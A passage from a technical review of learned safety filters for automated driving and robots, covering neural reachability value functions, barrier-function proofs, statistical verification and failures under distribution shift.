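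This is much stronger evidence than simulation alone, but it supports a narrow claim. The specification requires the car's centre of gravity to stay inside the corridor, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation. There was no other traffic, and the real courses were an oval and a bean-shaped loop.

### Building the safe set from an obstacle map

Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, designed a filter for robots that discover obstacles as they move. It starts from an occupancy grid, a map that marks each small square around the robot as free or occupied, and calculates the distance d to the nearest occupied square. The estimated value is then

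V = d − r, with r ≥ 0.

Here r is the output of a neural network whose last step prevents negative values, so V can never exceed the present distance d. The true value function has the same bound, because it takes a minimum over time that includes the present. Inside an observed obstacle d is negative, so V is negative too. The predicted safe set therefore excludes every observed obstacle, whatever the network has learned.

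The guarantee does not cover states where a collision has become unavoidable. In the earlier example, where a car is 30 m from a stationary lorry and needs 33 m to stop, the correct r is about 33 m and V is −3 m. A network that outputs r = 10 m would still satisfy the construction, but it would give a margin of 20 m. Training still determines the part of the safe set that depends on speed and steering.

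Derajić and colleagues used two networks to keep the filter fast. A large one processes each new map and sets the weights of a small one, which the filter evaluates 200 times per second. The training targets came from ordinary grid solutions for thousands of maps. Computing them took 1.2 hours for a ground robot with three state variables and 16.3 hours for a quadcopter with four, so the grid method's poor scaling with the number of state variables still limits training.

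A real ground robot using the filter completed all ten runs among randomly placed obstacles. With three planners that lacked the filter, it completed 20%, 40% and 70% of its runs. But after only ten successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A version without the built-in exclusion also completed all ten runs, so the test doesn't show how much the exclusion helps.

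The method assumes that obstacles stand still and that new ones first appear at the edge of the map. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van breaks both assumptions. The scale is also far from that of road driving. The robot moved at 1 m/s on a map 6 m wide, and a car at 20 m/s would cover the 3 m from the centre to the edge in 0.15 seconds.

### Why the sign of the error matters

No network reproduces the value function exactly. An estimate that is too low only causes unnecessary interventions, but one that is too high near the edge of the safe set causes false-safe errors. When the toy car is 25 m from the obstacle, the true value is −2 m. An error of −3 m does not change the filter's decision, but an error of +3 m leads the filter to accept a state from which the car will crash.

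DeepReach's loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Givens and colleagues compared its output with accurate solutions for a pursuit game between two aircraft. The estimate was too high at about a third of states when the network learned the game in three relative variables, and at about half when it learned the same game in six absolute variables.

A network can reach zero training loss and still overestimate safety. For a vehicle avoiding obstacles without an adversary, Jang and Xiao prove that any function that starts from the correct margin and satisfies the equation at almost every point lies on or above the true value. The value function has creases where the best manoeuvre changes, for example from a left swerve to a right one. Random training points practically never fall exactly on a crease, so creases in the wrong places may not raise the loss.

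Safety critics are also biased upward, because the recursion picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often an overestimate. If every available action has a true value of −1 m and the estimates are off by up to 2 m in either direction, the highest of many estimates will be close to +1 m. The racing filter had errors of this kind. When Oh and colleagues let it search all actions for the one closest to the driver's command, it was not safe enough. They then restricted the search to 2,000 actions on a line between that command and the learned fallback, which produced the near-zero failures in the user study.

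### ConDR: a one-sided loss

ConDR, published in November 2026, alters DeepReach so that the remaining errors tend to be cautious. It writes the value as the present margin minus an always-positive quantity, much as Derajić and colleagues do. It also changes the target for the residual r. A positive residual means the value falls too slowly as the look-ahead grows and is therefore too high, so ConDR penalises any residual above −ε, where ε is a small safety margin. A slight training error then still leaves the residual below zero.

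A network could satisfy this condition by classifying every state as unsafe, and one did so in a test without further penalties. ConDR therefore adds a term that pushes the value up until it meets one of its two limits. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the altered problem never exceeds the true value and is at most ετ below it. With ε = 0.02 and a one-second game, the difference is at most 0.02 units of distance, compared with a collision radius of 0.25 in the aircraft game.

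In the six-variable aircraft game, ConDR accepted 0.06% of unsafe states, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach. In exchange, it rejected 0.65% of safe states instead of 0.32%. The researchers then used each network as a switching filter in simulation:

| Simulated system | Collisions without a filter | With DeepReach | With ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
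| Two aircraft, 6 variables | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cooperating cars, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The aircraft started from states known to be safe and faced a learned adversary. Nobody could verify that the two larger systems started from safe states, so some of their collisions may have been unavoidable. With three cars, ConDR intervened as often as DeepReach but cut collisions by two-thirds.

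The 7.8% in the second row is a clearer failure of the filter, since a perfect filter would have prevented all of those collisions. It also shows that a low misclassification rate can be a poor measure of driving performance. A switching filter waits until the estimated value reaches zero, so it always acts near the edge of the safe set, where small errors in the value or the evasive action matter most.

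The proof covers only the exact solution. The trained network still violated the required inequality at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach. In the aircraft games, ConDR's collision rate began to rise once the aircraft's speeds differed from the modeled speeds by about 2%, the size of ε. A larger ε allows for more error but rejects more safe states.

### The local-window method: many obstacles at once

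The method of Jang and Xiao, also from November 2026, trains one network for changing arrangements of obstacles. It first caps the safety margin at a constant δ, so any larger distance counts as δ. The cap leaves the safe set unchanged, but obstacles farther away than vτ + δ, where v is the maximum speed and τ is the time horizon, can't affect the value. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s, a three-second horizon and a cap of 5 m, the network would need to consider only obstacles within 65 m.

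The network accepts up to six round obstacles within this window. If there are more, the method merges neighbouring ones into larger circles that cover them, which can only make the filter more cautious. The network evaluates all the obstacles together, so it can detect a dead end that the shortcut of taking the smallest single-obstacle value would miss.

Training enlarges the set of accepted states while penalising violations of the inequality that keeps the estimated value below the true value. It also searches for obstacle layouts with the worst violations and trains on them. Adding this search lowered the violation rate on two million new layouts from 0.22% to 0.08%.

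Jang and Xiao tested a simulated car moving at constant speed in nine kinds of scene, some with 36 obstacles but never more than six in a window. Their network accepted between 96.7% and 99.9% of the safe states on average. They detected no unsafe states among those it accepted, and the car never collided. Each of the six other methods failed in at least one kind of scene. Their retrained version of the filter by Derajić and colleagues accepted some unsafe states in every scene and collided in up to 2.7% of drives, although it needed converted inputs and had less than half the training time. DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene, for 10 to 48 minutes, still collided in 0.2% to 0.7% of drives.

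The share of safe states that the network accepted fell to between 86% and 94% when a window contained more than six obstacles. In one cluttered scene, the network accepted 784 unsafe grid points, about one in 100,000, all involving merged obstacles larger than any in the training data. Two collisions also occurred in 48,000 drives from states that were actually safe, because the evasive action derived from the network was wrong.

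A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables collided in 0.16% of flights among dense obstacles when it used the method, less often than with competing methods. However, the method accepted only 79% of the states known to be safe there. Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee for the trained network. Their problem also includes no disturbances or moving obstacles, so the results don't cover another driver who brakes or changes lanes.

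### Which assumptions change

RSS treats longitudinal and lateral motion separately, relies on known lane geometry, and checks cars in pairs. The neural designs differ in which of these simplifications they drop, and they need other assumptions instead.

| Design | What it no longer assumes | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Racing filter, Oh and colleagues | Simple equations of motion | The simulator matches the car, opponents behave as in training, and only the nearest one matters |
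| Context-conditioned filter | Separate braking and cornering, one fixed track and friction value | The friction input and vehicle model are accurate, and the corridor is free of traffic |
| Obstacle-map filter, Derajić and colleagues | Known lanes and obstacle shapes | Obstacles are stationary, visible in time and similar to those in the training maps |
| ConDR, Givens and colleagues | Pairwise interaction | The equations of motion are nearly exact, and training errors between sampled points are small |
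| Local-window method, Jang and Xiao | Pairwise checks and a fixed scene | Obstacles are stationary circles, in arrangements within the trained range |

None of these designs has handled several independent human drivers on a real road. ConDR's nine-variable test includes three cars, but they cooperate, and the full-size car that stayed in its corridor was alone in the test area. The new assumptions are also harder to inspect. A regulator can read an RSS braking limit and argue that it should be higher, but a critic's assumptions about opponents are spread across millions of simulated steps.

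## What the mathematical guarantees cover

Some learned filters come with a theorem, although nobody can read the network's assumptions from its weights. The mathematics is usually sound, but the theorem's conditions may not hold on the road. Most of these theorems use one of two kinds of proof. A coverage proof shows that a safety inequality holds at many sample states and extends the result to all states close to them. A sampling proof uses the number of failures among randomly drawn states to put an upper bound on how common failures can be.

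### From sample points to a region

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) published what they believed was the first safety proof for a control barrier function (CBF) learned from demonstrations. Their method uses recorded states and actions from a safe expert, such as a human driver, and assumes the designer knows the equations of motion exactly.

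The CBF inequality is dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0, where h is the learned safety margin. Write q for the left-hand side when the car applies the action the expert took at a given sample. The proof then has three steps:

1. Training makes q at least γ at every sample, so the inequality holds there with something to spare.
2. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast q can change. Moving a distance ε away from the sample changes q by at most Lε.
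3. Within ε of the sample, q is therefore at least γ − Lε, which is not negative as long as Lε ≤ γ.

With L = 4 and γ = 0.2, ε can be at most 0.05. At that distance from a sample, q can fall from 0.2 to zero but no lower.

The proof requires every state in the region to lie within ε of some sample in the data. Where the samples leave a gap, the theorem doesn't apply and the inequality may fail.

Two similar checks make h positive well inside the sampled region and negative in a thin layer around it, so the learned safe set lies within the region that the data covers. If the equations of motion are right, a car that starts in this set and obeys the filter never leaves it, so the filter keeps the car close to its data. This guarantee doesn't extend to things the car can't control. If the state includes a pedestrian's position, the equations must also describe how the pedestrian moves.

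### How many samples a coverage proof needs

Suppose the region is a cube with sides of length 1, and distance means the largest difference in any one variable. With ε = 0.05, each sample covers a small cube with sides of 0.1, so the designer needs ten samples per variable. That makes 10⁵ samples for five variables and 10¹⁰ for ten. A car that recorded ten samples per second, each in a different small cube, would collect 10⁵ in under three hours and 10¹⁰ in about 32 years. Two cars on an open surface need five variables, and three cars need nine.

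Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their theorem on a problem with two variables. Their margin of 0.01 and spacing of 0.0167 allowed q to change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. Covering a unit cube in six dimensions at the same spacing would take about 700 million samples. Their other experiments, with two aircraft on a collision course, had six variables, and the evidence came from simulation. For every starting position they tried, the learned function steered the aircraft away from each other, whether the demonstrations came from an automatic controller or from people playing a video game.

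Expert demonstrations make the task easier because experts visit only a small part of the state space. But the region covered by the proof shrinks with the data, and experts rarely visit the states just before a crash, where a filter matters most. Robey and colleagues therefore advise using demonstrations that show how to move away from danger.

Computing the constant L exactly for a neural network is intractable in general, and the simplest upper bound, the product of the sizes of its layers, is very loose. The proof also requires a limit on how fast the network's gradient changes, and in 2020 the only general method known to Robey and colleagues was to estimate this from samples, which can miss the steepest spot. If the true L in the example were 8 instead of 4, the spacing would have to halve, which would multiply the number of samples by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

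### The camera experiment of 2021

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues extended the proof to a car with an imperfect model and a camera (*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, 2021). They subtracted an allowance from q for the largest possible error in each. The theorem assumes that these error limits hold throughout the region and that no two states produce the same camera image.

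The test task was lane keeping in the CARLA driving simulator. An automatic controller that knew the exact state supplied the demonstrations by driving a left turn. A small network learned the barrier function from four variables, including the car's speed, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. In one version, the car received exact values for all four. In the other, a second network estimated the sideways distance from dashboard camera images, while the remaining three values were still exact.

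On a course not used in training, the version with exact measurements collided once. The camera version, which had no exact sideways distance, fell further behind the expert controller in keeping to the path.

The experiment was an early demonstration that a barrier function can work with camera images, but it did not establish that the theorem's conditions held. The researchers set the camera error limit to 0.1 and picked the Lipschitz constants by hand. The conditions would have been hard to meet. With a margin of 0.01 and a camera error of up to 0.1, the theorem can apply only if q changes by no more than 0.1 per unit of state, however densely the data covers the region. The error limit must also hold for every image the car could receive in that region, which good results on the training images can't establish.

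### Verifying the network itself

A computer can also check a whole region without relying on samples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each piece, it calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the equations of motion. If even the least favourable values within these bounds satisfy the CBF inequality, the whole piece passes. If even the most favourable values violate it, the piece contains a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits the piece along its longest edge and checks the new pieces.

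The method certified the entire region in all six benchmark problems, taking between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes per problem on a desktop computer. The slowest problem required about three million pieces, and the largest network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. A general-purpose solver took more than ten minutes on the problem the new method finished in 1.7 seconds, and it timed out on two others.

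Verification of this kind covers the points between samples and replaces estimated Lipschitz constants with calculated bounds. It is the strongest available answer to the concern that a network might misbehave between its training points. But Vertovec and colleagues name the number of state variables and network size as the two main obstacles, and their benchmarks are far simpler than traffic.

The result also holds only for the motion model the designer supplies. In the earlier wet-road example, the filter assumed the car could brake at 6 m/s² when it could manage only 4 m/s². A verifier that also assumed 6 m/s² would not detect the error.

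The guarantee still depends on the model's accuracy when a model learned from data replaces the equations. Linear bounds also work for a neural network model of the car's motion, but the proof then shows only that the barrier function is valid for that model, which may be wrong on roads it was not trained on. The equations in this study also leave out other drivers. To include one, the designer would have to assume a limit on that driver's actions, as RSS and reachability methods do.

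Bhave and Khound (2026) point out in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that earlier verified barrier functions each hold for one fixed arrangement of obstacles. If an obstacle moves, the designer has to train and verify again. Bhave and Khound instead describe the vehicle's state relative to an obstacle and prove that one check then applies to every obstacle of the same type, wherever it is.

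This works only if the relative description contains everything that affects how it changes. Bhave and Khound give the example of an aircraft that can thrust only along its own axis. It can use its engine to brake when it approaches an obstacle from above, but from below it can only cut its thrust and let gravity slow it. A barrier function that receives the distance and speed but not the direction treats the two cases alike. A car filter that receives the gap and the speeds but not the slope of the road would have the same defect, since a car stops sooner uphill than downhill.

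The guarantee holds until the state leaves the verified region. It also assumes that one action can satisfy the constraints for all obstacles. This assumption fails when a car must swerve left for one vehicle and stay in lane for another. Bhave and Khound checked the conditions for their trained networks on random samples and describe the result as a statistical estimate rather than a proof over the whole region.

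MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025), in *CPED-NCBFs*, also used a statistical method, conformal prediction, to check barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations. They chose it because they found that existing verification methods often give loose, overcautious bounds. They tested it on point masses and simple wheeled robots.

### Bounding the failure rate with random samples

A sampling proof treats the network as a black box. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies one to learned value functions such as those from DeepReach. The method draws random states from the set the network classifies as safe, simulates the learned evasive manoeuvre from each, and counts the collisions.

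Suppose that more than a fraction ε of this set leads to a collision. Each draw then passes with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent draws all pass with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. The tester chooses N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β,

where β is the accepted risk of being misled by a lucky sample. For a failure rate of 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives

N ≥ ln(10⁻¹⁰) / ln(0.99) = 23.026 / 0.01005 ≈ 2,291.05.

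If 2,292 independent samples pass without a violation, the violation rate is therefore at most 1%, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

The formula does not depend on the number of state variables. The ten-dimensional coverage proof needed ten billion samples, while this proof needs only 2,292. Its conclusion is much weaker, however, because up to 1% of the accepted states may be unsafe, and nobody knows which ones. Reducing that limit to one in a million would take about 23 million samples without a violation.

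The 1% is an upper limit on the share of starting states from which the learned manoeuvre fails to avoid a collision. The tester draws these states from the learned safe set using a chosen distribution, such as a uniform one, and simulates the manoeuvre from each state up to a fixed time horizon. The limit applies to that distribution and doesn't mean that at most 1% of journeys end in a crash. The rate per kilometre could be higher or lower.

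Lin and Bansal consider problems without an opponent, where one successful simulation proves that a state is safe for the simulated time horizon. With a hostile driver, a successful simulation would show only that the car avoided the particular driver simulated. They leave worst-case disturbances to future research.

Their method also allows for some failures. If k of the N samples end in a collision, the condition becomes

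Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

In a test with three simulated cars, requiring zero failures gave a 99.999% guarantee for 56% of the state space. Accepting a few failures lowered the guarantee to 99.974% but extended it to 81% of the state space.

Engineers call this approach scenario optimisation. Conformal prediction leads to the same formula, and Lin and Bansal prove that its common split form, which sets aside part of the data for calibration, is in general a case of scenario optimisation. Conformal results often give the probability that the next draw will pass, which is at least 2,292/2,293, or 99.96%, after 2,292 passes. This figure is higher than 99%, but it is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, while the 99% figure holds for the sample actually drawn, except with probability β.

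### How much of the state space passes

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare ways of training value functions. For each method, they looked for the largest part of the learned safe set with a violation rate of at most 1% at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. They used the term "verified volume" for that part's share of the state space.

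In one problem, two cars had to pass each other where a stranded vehicle narrowed the road, so one had to give way early. In the other, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| States tested | New method: accepted as safe | New method: verified | DeepReach variant: accepted | Reinforcement learning: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
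| Two cars, typical starting states | 100% | 100% | 0% | 99.97% |
| Two cars, all states | 4.99% | 3.76% | 0.67% | 13.19% |
| Quadrotor, all states | 3.73% | 3.65% | 2.06% | 67.67% |

The verified volume of both competing methods was zero in every row. The reinforcement learning results show that a network's own classification can be unreliable. In the first row, the network classified nearly every state as safe, but its manoeuvres succeeded from only 3.5% of them.

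The percentages for all states are low, but most random states put a car on course for an obstacle at high speed or facing away from its goal, so no method could succeed from them. The new method's manoeuvres succeeded from 5.32% of all two-car states, and the verified 3.76% is about 70% of that.

Even the 100% in the first row allows failures. Of 100,000 simulations from typical starting states, 286 failed. By Lin and Bansal's formula, the violation rate is at most about 0.4% at the same confidence, well within the 1% limit. But one failure in every 350 encounters at a narrow passage would be unacceptable on a public road. The test also used one learned policy to coordinate both cars, so it provides little evidence about encounters with an independent human driver.

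Feng and colleagues also trained a racing filter that takes more than 16,000 inputs, mostly from an overhead image of the track. It had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds each, including on tracks that were new to it. Even if all 50 trials were independent, the formula would only give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

### What a shift does to the bound

A sampling proof applies only if the states or scenes the filter encounters in use come from the same distribution as the sample. In a simulator, the tester can choose that distribution. For road driving, the sample comes from recordings, and nobody controls how often the car later meets each kind of scene.

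Suppose a test on recorded scenes shows that a filter's violation rate is at most 1%. If no scene is more than 20 times as frequent in use as in the recordings, violations are also at most 20 times as frequent, so the rate in use is at most 20 × 1% = 20%. The rate can reach this limit. If snow makes up 1% of the recordings, a filter that fails in every snowy scene and no others still meets the 1% limit, but it fails 20% of the time in a region where snow makes up 20% of driving.

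A second bound uses the total-variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A violation is one such event, so its probability in use is at most 1% + δ. In the snow example δ is 19 percentage points, so the bound is again 20%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the bound both on average and for a fixed calibration sample. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives it by pairing each draw from one distribution with a draw from the other so that the two differ with probability δ.

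The two bounds can differ greatly. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a shift that makes one small group of cases about 21 times as frequent and leaves everything else almost unchanged. This happens if a rare kind of scene makes up about 0.05% of the sample but about 1% of the scenes encountered in use. The bound based on the ratio is then a violation rate of 21%, while the bound based on δ, which is about one percentage point, is 2%.

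Neither bound limits the violation rate in a kind of scene that was absent from the sample. If such scenes make up 3% of driving and nothing else changes, the overall violation rate is still at most about 4%. But the filter could fail in every new scene without exceeding that limit, so for those scenes the bound is 100%. *C-GRPO* describes the out-of-distribution case as "completely uncontrolled".

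### Can designers correct for the shift?

If designers know how much more or less frequent each kind of scene has become, they can weight the calibration data to match. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) traces this method to Tibshirani and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that it restores the guarantee when the frequency ratios are known. The method requires that only the frequencies change, and not what follows from a given scene. Drivers in another country may respond differently to the same merge, and reweighting can't correct for that or for scenes missing from the calibration data.

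The ratios are also hard to evaluate in high dimensions, which has held back the practical use of conformal methods under shift, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). That paper avoids the problem by limiting how far a new policy may depart from the tested one, which keeps the ratio below a chosen value. A car maker could do the same when it updates a planner, but it can't limit how far the weather or other drivers depart from last year's recordings.

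Testers may learn even a rough value of δ only after failures. Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor had a miss rate ten percentage points higher in Boston than in Singapore. If the measured rates were exact, δ between the two sets of scenes would be at least that large, but the testers needed labelled dangerous scenes from Boston to measure the difference.

A filter can also cause a distribution shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the safety margins changes how the vehicles or robots behave, which may change the distribution of future errors and invalidate the guarantee. For example, if a filter leaves longer gaps in traffic, drivers might cut in more often than they do in the recordings.

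Switching filters have this problem even on a familiar road, because they act only at the edge of the learned safe set, while the tester may have sampled starting states from the whole set. Suppose 1% of the states in the set are unsafe, and all of them lie in an outermost layer that makes up 2% of the set. The filter passes the test, but half of the states in that layer are unsafe, so about half of its interventions could fail. Sampling the states in which the filter takes over would reveal this.

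### How the RSS guarantee differs

The RSS guarantee is also conditional, since it assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than b_lead. But its conditions concern physical quantities in the present scene. The automated car can measure the gap and the speeds, within the accuracy of its sensors. It can't measure in advance how hard the car in front can brake, but if that car brakes at 10 m/s² and b_lead is 8 m/s², a single measurement shows that the condition has failed.

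A single scene can't show whether it was "drawn from the same distribution" as the sample. One snowy scene, for example, doesn't show whether snow makes up 1% of the car's driving, as in the sample, or 20%. Over 20 independent scenes, the car would encounter an average of 0.2 snowy scenes at the first rate and 4 at the second. A series of scenes can therefore provide evidence, but only after the car has driven through them.

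| Guarantee | Main condition | What the car can check in the present scene |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | Others stay within fixed limits, and measurements are correct | Gaps and speeds, and a broken limit once it happens |
| Coverage proof | A sample lies within ε, and L and the model are correct | Distance to the nearest sample |
| Verified network | The state is in the verified region, and the model is correct | Whether the state is in the region, and whether the car moves as predicted |
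| Sampling proof | The scene comes from the tested distribution | Nothing conclusive |

Coverage proofs and verified networks are closer to RSS than sampling proofs are, in that their conditions also concern the present state, provided the car can measure it. Both methods become impractical as the number of variables grows, so the filters with the richest inputs tend to have only statistical support.

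Like learned filters, RSS depends on the distribution of driving behavior when its limits are chosen. The theorem gives no failure rate, so finding one requires estimating how often real drivers exceed b_lead. The sampling formula applies to that estimate. The earlier estimate from the campus recordings in Aachen was of this kind, and using it for a motorway would also introduce a distribution shift.

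RSS therefore depends on data too, but only through a few parameters that the proof takes as given. If lead cars turn out to brake at 10 m/s², an engineer can raise b_lead from 8 to 10, and the theorem applies again with a longer following distance. If the distribution changes, a sampling proof needs a sample from the new distribution, and perhaps a new network if that sample contains too many failures.

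## How learned filters fail outside their training distribution

A learned filter's network computes a number for any input of the right size, even one far from the training data, and the filter classifies the scene as safe if that number is positive. Some newer filters also estimate how uncertain the number is, but many cannot signal that a scene is unfamiliar.

Suppose a network has learned, from data at speeds of up to 20 m/s, to predict the safety margin, which is how much room a car braking at 6 m/s² will have left when it stops behind a stationary lorry. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 33 m, and it grows by about 3.3 m for each additional metre per second. Many networks fit curves with straight-line pieces, so beyond the data this one may continue at the same slope, as if the stopping distance at 30 m/s were 67 m. The true distance is 75 m, because stopping distance grows with the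 square of the speed. If the lorry is 70 m away, the network returns a margin of about +3 m, although the car needs 5 m more than it has. The filter can't detect the error, because the network could return the same value for a correct prediction at a familiar speed.

A learned filter can make errors outside its training distribution when other road users behave differently than in the training data, objects look unfamiliar, the car or road surface responds differently, or the filter's own interventions lead the car into new states.

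### Unfamiliar drivers, objects and roads

Suppose a filter was trained to judge overtaking in traffic where oncoming cars hold their speed. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs six seconds in the opposite lane, and an oncoming car is 300 m away at 20 m/s. Together they cover 270 m in that time, so the filter accepts the manoeuvre with 30 m to spare. If the oncoming driver then accelerates at 2 m/s², that car covers another 36 m, and the two meet before the overtaking car is back in its lane. Only the oncoming driver's acceleration was new. The positions and speeds at the moment of decision were ordinary, so checking whether they resembled the training data would not have revealed the problem.

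Unfamiliar objects cause errors earlier, in perception. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated car driving into a painted wall because its driving network interpreted the wall as open road. A learned filter that relied on the same camera features could easily fail along with the driving network. It would compute the margin as if the lane were empty, so the result would be high.

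A change in the car or the road surface may not appear in the filter's inputs. A critic trained only on dry roads, with distance and speed as its inputs, would make the same error as the filter in the earlier wet-road example, but it would have no braking figure for an engineer to correct. Its learned fallback could also be wrong, since a swerve that works on dry asphalt can start a skid in the rain.

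### When the filter creates the unfamiliar state

A filter also changes which states the car reaches. If the filter takes over early, the car may brake halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre or cross a lane at an odd angle, and the fallback may have had little training in such states.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, found signs of this problem in a simulated highway task where a car had to overtake the vehicle ahead while another vehicle came towards it. The state had ten variables, covering the position and speed of all three vehicles and the car's heading. The planner kept a steady speed near the middle of the road and ignored the other vehicles. A run counted as a violation if the car hit another vehicle or left the road.

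The researchers trained five filters by reinforcement learning, with settings that differed only in the networks' random starting weights. Each filter had a value function and a learned fallback policy. To calibrate each filter with conformal prediction, they drew 10,000 states, each from a separate simulated run, let the fallback policy drive from each state, and compared the safety value it achieved with the one the value function had predicted. From these comparisons they computed an allowance q that covers the value function's overestimate in 94% of cases. After calibration, a filter takes over when the predicted value of the next state falls to q instead of zero.

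| Filter | Allowance q | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 (46%) |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 4 (8%) |
| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 11 (22%) |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 1 (2%) |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 2 (4%) |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 3 (6%) |
| Ensemble, new choice of fallback at each step | One per filter | 2 (4%) |
| Ensemble, same fallback until the danger is over | One per filter | 3 (6%) |

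All five filters did better than no filter, but two that differed only in their starting weights had violations in 1 and 11 of 50 runs (2% and 22%). The individual rates are uncertain, since one violation in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 9% at 95% confidence, but the difference between the two filters is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tabbara and colleagues expected a larger, more cautious allowance to mean fewer violations, but the rate didn't fall steadily as they increased it. They attribute this to the small number of runs and to distribution shift. During training, each fallback took over only when the value reached zero, so it learned mainly from states in which the planner was about to enter the unsafe set. A large allowance makes it take over much earlier, when the car may still be far from other vehicles and the road edges. Its training included few such states,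 so its actions there can be unpredictable. They conclude that filter 2, which had the largest allowance, intervened too often and was most affected by the shift.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that filter 2 was badly trained. The five filters rank in the same order by allowance as by violations, and a large allowance means that the network had greatly overestimated its own fallback. Filter 2 was also the weak exception at other calibration settings, where its allowance was different. Both causes may have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

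### What calibration and the ensemble changed

Calibration corrects a network's overestimates for states like those in the calibration runs. Tabbara and colleagues collected those runs with the takeover threshold at zero and then moved it, which changed the states the car visited. The 94% figure depends on the assumption that the two sets of states are statistically interchangeable, and they acknowledge that the new threshold may violate it.

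The ensemble combines the five calibrated filters. The planner keeps control as long as at least one filter gives the next state a positive value after subtracting its allowance. When none does, the ensemble uses the fallback of the filter with the highest remaining value. It tends not to use the fallbacks of weak filters because their large allowances lower their values. The ensemble's violation rate of 4% to 6% was close to that of the best single filter and below the average of 8%. This is useful because a designer may not know in advance which filter is best.

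An ensemble only partly protects against a bad member. An ensemble of just filters 1 and 2 had violations in 12% of runs, compared with 8% for filter 1 alone. Choosing the highest of several values also favours overestimates, the same bias that affects safety critics. And if all the members lack the same kind of training data, they can all be wrong at once. The other two vehicles in this study held their speed throughout each run, so none of the five filters was trained on an oncoming driver who accelerates.

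Tabbara and colleagues add a second calibration step to account for the distribution shift the filter causes. They run the finished filter from N new starting states and count the k runs that end in a violation. The probability of a safe run then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose mean is (N − k)/(N + 1). For two violations in 50 runs, the mean is 48/51, or 94%. These runs include the filter's interventions, so the figure is valid for the filter as used, but only in the same kind of three-vehicle traffic. The step measures the weakness of the fallback but does not fix it. As a possible fix, they suggest training on runs with several different takeover thresholds.

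### New obstacle layouts

Most experiments on changed surroundings use simple robots or aircraft. Bhave and Khound used an aircraft that brakes less well when it approaches an obstacle from below. They trained two barrier functions in the same way, one with the obstacle's direction and one without, to measure the harm done by leaving the direction out.

The aircraft started at speed from 288 points below an obstacle, and braking alone could have prevented a collision from 65 of them. The barrier that lacked the direction failed to prevent 16 of these 65 collisions, and the other barrier failed to prevent 5. In 203 approaches from above, the two barriers performed about equally, with 4 and 5 collisions. The wrong coordinates were therefore harmful only in approaches from below, where the missing direction mattered.

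An average can hide a defect of this kind. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, Bhave and Khound compared a barrier based on the full state with one that left out part of the aircraft's orientation and rotation. Near the edge of the safe set, both met the safety condition in at least 99.9% of general sample states. At hover, the full-state barrier met it in 99.1% of samples, but the incomplete one in only 69.6%.

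With the full description, the quadrotor barrier worked on new maps without retraining. The quadrotor had no collisions in 576 runs from rest on 48 maps not used in training, although the researchers had used half of these maps while developing the controller. The controller also simulated each action before executing it and braked if the result looked unsafe. Without this check, 5 of the 576 runs ended in a collision. All the obstacles were stationary spheres.

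*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tested a robot dog on maps that differed from its training maps by increasing amounts. A learned policy proposes how fast the robot should walk and turn, and a hand-written filter checks whether the robot could still stop without hitting anything its laser scanner has detected. The policy was trained with the filter on, using five simulated maps with round obstacles of one size. The low-shift test map kept the obstacles in rows but added more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map had narrower passages. The high-shift map had even narrower passages and obstacles of several sizes, one of them square.

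The robot reached its goal in 99.7% of runs on the training maps. On the new maps, it did so in 98.8% of runs under low shift, 88.6% under medium shift and 61.4% under high shift. All other runs on the new maps failed. These failures include falls and contact with the boundary wall as well as collisions with obstacles, so the obstacle collision rate alone may be lower than the figures below.

| Method | Failures, low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
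|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |
| Filter that checks only the present moment | 41.0% | 56.8% | 82.0% |
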